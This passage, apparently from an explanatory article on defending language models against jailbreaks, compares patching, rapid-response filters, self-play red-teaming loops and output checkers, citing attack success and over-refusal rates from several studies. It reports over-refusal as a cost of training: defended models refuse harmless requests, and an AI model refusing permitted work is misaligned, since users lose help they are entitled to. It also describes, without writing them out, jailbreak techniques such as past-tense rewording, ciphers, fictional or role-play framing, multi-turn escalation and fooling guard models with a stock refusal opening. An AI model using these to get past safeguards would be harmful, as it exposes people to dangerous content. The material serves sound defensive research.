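The two attacks worked equally well on the older model. On the newer one, the strings barely worked and the past tense worked better than before. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that newer models can be patched against known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. This is plausible, but strings optimized on Vicuna may transfer less well to GPT-4o, and a new search aimed at GPT-4o might have found better ones.

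Other defenses have failed soon after release. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 that resisted attacks well until March 2024, when researchers got past it by hiding requests in programming tasks.

### Average and worst case

People can look at the same record of patches and disagree about whether patching works, because they have different quantities in mind. Let aₖ be the attack success rate for wording k, and wₖ the share of harmful requests that use that wording. Then:

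average = Σₖ wₖ · aₖ

worst case = maxₖ aₖ

Average performance across wordings applies to people who ask in whatever words occur to them, while worst-case performance applies to an attacker who tries different wordings and keeps the one that works best.

With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's rates were 1% for direct requests, 47% for the future tense and 65% for the past tense. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are direct and 5% come in each of the other two forms. The average is then 6.5%. A patch that cuts past-tense success to zero halves the average to 3.25%, but the worst case falls only to 47%, because the attacker switches to the future tense. If the developer had patched the future tense instead, the worst case would still be 65%. (The two tense figures allow 20 attempts, so they overstate the risk from someone who asks once.)

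After both patches, the average would be 0.9% and the worst case 1%, but only if no other wording works. The worst case covers every wording an attacker can find, including those no developer has tested. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that can apply up to three of about 200 strategies in a row, which gives roughly 200³, or 8 million, sequences, too many for any developer to patch one by one.

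The average matters more for common, minor harms, where total damage depends on how many requests succeed, while the worst case matters more when a single answer could do serious damage.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 33%.

A patch can therefore look much better in a one-attempt test than in practice. Cutting the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 2% is a tenfold reduction for someone who asks once, but for someone who tries 20 times, the chance of at least one success only falls from 99% to 33%. To keep that 20-attempt chance below 1%, the developer would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.05%.

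Real attempts are not independent, as the past-tense results on GPT-4o showed. If the 2% came from a few requests that always succeeded while the rest never did, the rate would still be 2% after 20 attempts, so a developer who wants the 20-attempt rate has to measure it.

Limiting the number of attempts also helps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. If a service detected every failed attempt and closed the account after five, an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt would succeed about 10% of the time instead of 33%. The attacker could open another account, so the gain depends on how hard that is.

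### The best case for patching

The strongest evidence for patching comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). They studied how well a developer could block a new kind of attack after seeing it once, instead of trying to build a system that resists every attack.

They used six known strategies, including fictional or programming scenes built around a request, ciphers, and conversations that approach a subject gradually. None was a plain change of tense. The procedure had four steps:

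1. Take one successful attack from each strategy.
2. Have Llama-3.1 70B write 1,000 variants of each, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Mix the variants with an equal number of harmless user messages and fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a filter that reads messages before the chatbot does.
4. Adjust the filter's threshold so that, on the training data, it refuses about as many harmless messages as before.

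The chatbots behind the filter (GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B) did not change. Averaged over the three, the success rate of the six strategies on new requests fell by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of altered versions of the strategies fell by a factor of more than 15.

The filter worked much better when trained on variants, which supports augmentation. When Peng and colleagues trained it on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Replacing the weakest variant-writing model with the strongest reduced attack success by only about 40%.

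But Peng and colleagues' "out-of-distribution" attacks were altered versions of strategies the filter had already seen. For ciphers, the altered version used Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes. So the result does not show that a filter trained on past-tense questions would catch an unrelated rewording.

The comparison with simpler filters shows how much the method of patching matters. In one alternative, a language model wrote text-matching rules from the same examples. After one example per strategy, the rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions of those attacks than the fine-tuned filter did.

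The fine-tuned filter refused only slightly more harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This was an easy test because WildChat's compilers had already removed inappropriate content, so the collection probably contained few borderline questions. Peng and colleagues also suspect that part of the good result came from training the filter on WildChat messages. Patching a filter instead of the model still risks over-refusal, as Jordan's tests of Claude Opus 5 showed.

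Some generated variants also no longer contained the harmful request, so training on them could teach the filter to block harmless messages.

Peng and colleagues limit their claim to failures that each do little damage, which gives a developer time to notice and respond before the harm builds up. They write that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer could cause substantial harm. Rapid response also depends on finding the attack, which is easier if most people who discover one report it.

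### Loops that find their own attacks

A developer who waits for attackers to reveal a weakness is always a step behind them. The developer can instead run an automated loop that trains or prompts one model to attack another and uses the successful attacks as training data.

In early versions, developers searched for weaknesses in a fixed model and retrained it in a later step. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method for generating diverse adversarial prompts, as an example of this kind of search.

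Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed model used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whatever request it started from. When the defending model kept learning too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, because the attacker lost its reward for any tactic that stopped working.

Self-RedTeam has one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers, and a separate judge model scores the result. Half of the starting requests are harmless. The defender loses points for refusing those, and the attacker gains points for making it refuse. The loop therefore targets wrong refusals as well as harmful answers, which a loop with only harmful requests would not do.

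Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate attacker and defender models in a system called AdvGame. They argue that an attacker rewarded for any bad result would learn to make the defender produce gibberish, so they instead reward the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. On a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, the defender gave harmful answers 8.5% of the time when the attacker's training continued, compared with 16.6% when it stopped.

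These systems come with a theoretical argument about the worst case. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender in turns, and prove that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at the game's equilibrium. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, it could score higher by refusing, so it would not be playing its best response and the game would not be at equilibrium.

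The proof assumes that the reward correctly identifies unsafe answers. It also describes an endpoint that training may never reach, and Wen and colleagues say that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. In practice, a defender has been trained only against the attacks that its own attacker found.

### What the loops cost in harmless requests

Paulus and colleagues compared their system with Self-RedTeam on the same tests. The first column of figures shows how often harmful requests succeeded when they came from a fixed set of disguised requests in WildJailbreak. The second shows how often they succeeded when PAIR, the attack that rewrites a request until it works, ran against each finished model. The last column shows how many harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests the model answered.

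| Model | Training | Fixed attacks | New PAIR search | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 69.6% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 37.2% | 98.4% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 7.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | None added | 58.6% | 42.5% | 98.8% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 23.7% | 72.8% |
| | AdvGame | 6.4% | 9.1% | 69.9% |

AdvGame lowered Qwen's helpfulness by about six points and Llama's by about 29, even though its training included harmless requests. On XSTest, the easier test of over-refusal, the same Llama model answered 88.0% of harmless questions, up from 84.4%, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the drop in helpfulness.

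The figures for Self-RedTeam on Llama depend on how the researchers trained it. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy. Liu and colleagues reported that theirs answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, but only 52.8% when they did not let the model reason privately before answering. Small changes to the training method can make over-refusal rise steeply, though a steep rise is not inevitable.

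Neither comparison follows refusals round by round, so it is unclear whether the cost keeps growing with each new patch or levels off.

### Whether earlier patches held

*Lifelong Safety Alignment* gives the clearest round-by-round record, and past-tense requests were among the known attacks its attacker started from. Wang and colleagues began with a model already trained with representation rerouting, a defense that changes how a model represents harmful content internally. They then ran two rounds of attack and retraining. To measure success, they gave the attacker eight tries at each of 100 new harmful requests:

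| Stage | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Original defender, attacker before training | 55% |
| Original defender, trained attacker | 73% |
| Defender after one round of retraining | 4% |
| Same defender, attacker trained further | 9% |
| Defender after two rounds of retraining | 7% |

The first retraining produced nearly all of the drop. The further fall from 9% to 7% in the second round is a difference of two requests and could be chance.

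Retraining on new attacks can make a model lose its resistance to earlier ones. To limit this, Wang and colleagues retrained the original defender in each round on the successful attacks they had collected, instead of continuing from the latest version. The model still resisted the earlier attacks, and after two rounds none of the six known attacks in the test succeeded, including past-tense rewording, which had worked on 2% of requests at the start.

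The attacker moved to other strategies, as expected from the patching cycle. Fictional scenes and role-play made up about a quarter of successful attacks in the first round and less than 5% in the second. They were replaced by neutral technical language (about 24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (about 22%).

The defender's average score on general ability tests stayed at about 56%, but its scores on individual tests changed. Its score fell from 75% to 68% on grade-school mathematics and from 60% to 54% on following instructions, and rose from 29% to 43% on one programming test. Wang and colleagues included XSTest in the training data to prevent over-refusal, so their study has no independent measure of how often the defender over-refuses.

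### Whether the defenders withstood a new attacker

A defender that resists the attacker it trained against may still be vulnerable to a different one. Wang and colleagues saw some sign of this when they tested an attack they had left out of the training loop. It succeeded on every request against the original defender, on 96% after one round of training, and on 38% after two.

Qi and colleagues ran a harder test on the released defenders from the lifelong study and MAGIC. Their automated attacker, which learns from each refusal and combines strategies, succeeded more than 92% of the time against all of them. This attacker is strong in general, with success rates above 90% on GPT-5.5, so the result does not mean that the loops made these models weaker. It does show that the 7% success rate of the lifelong study's own attacker is a poor guide to the worst case.

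Self-RedTeam gave only partial protection against X-Teaming, an attack that plans across several turns of conversation. On Qwen2.5 14B, Self-RedTeam lowered X-Teaming's success rate from 76% to 66% and roughly halved PAIR's, from 21.8% to 10.8%.

Qi and colleagues' own defense is a filter, which they update with attacks that their attacker finds against the current version. They disguise harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones, so that the filter cannot rely on the disguise itself. Its training loss has two parts:

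L = ℓ(disguised request, true label) + λ · ℓ(plain request, true label)

Here ℓ is the classification loss and λ, which Qi and colleagues set to 1, weights the plain requests so that the filter keeps recognizing them. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe requests across nine benchmarks and passed nearly all harmless ones on standard tests. But these are fixed benchmarks, and the researchers say that continued search exposes new weaknesses that require further updates.

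A loop can also work without any training. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent attacked a guardrail and another rewrote the guardrail's rules after each successful attack, checking the new rules against harmless requests. The system blocked 45% of attacks and almost no harmless requests.

Huang and colleagues' second experiment, on software vulnerabilities, measured how often repairs stopped an attack only by breaking the service it targeted, a problem that resembles over-refusal. Agents that cooperated without an attacker had a disruption rate of up to 60%, while the rate in the adversarial loop was zero. The attacker's precise reports helped the defending agent fix the weakness instead of removing whatever was near it.

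### Checking the answer instead of the question

All of these patches address how an attacker words a request. A developer can instead check the model's answer before the user sees it. If someone asks for dangerous instructions in the past tense, a useful answer still has to contain the instructions, so the checker does not need to recognize the rewording.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe adversarial training as repeatedly finding attacks and training on them, and call it "not a silver bullet." They doubt that developers can make models fully robust to jailbreaks, and recommend adding monitoring and other protections. A monitor can read the user's prompt, the model's draft answer, the earlier conversation or the user's past activity.

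Past-tense wording got many requests past both the input filter and the refusals of OpenAI's o1 models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the models' reasoning before answering acted as an implicit output filter, which made answers less informative rather than increasing refusals.

An output check also makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 2% of attempts, and a checker catches 90% of those answers. The rate per attempt falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts falls from 33% to about 4%. This assumes the checker is as good on the answers that slip past the model as on other harmful answers. Shah and colleagues expect different safeguards to fail in somewhat different cases, but note that research on one such combination has not measured the benefit.

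Andriushchenko and Flammarion's judge did a similar task, but it could compare each answer with the original, plainly worded request. A checker in a real service has only the reworded request, so it must decide whether an account of how people once did something is history or a usable method without a plain statement of what the user wanted.

Checking answers also takes time. A service that shows text as the model writes it must either check unfinished answers or make users wait. Peng and colleagues chose an input filter partly for this reason. They assumed that a developer could identify harmful answers only after sending them. That would be too late to block the first successful attack, but it would provide examples for the next patch.

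Surface wording can mislead output checkers too. A guard model with the refusal shortcut that Feng and colleagues found can pass a harmful answer because the answer opens with a stock refusal. An attacker who could get a model to open its answers that way could get harmful ones past the checker, and the developer would have to patch that weakness too.
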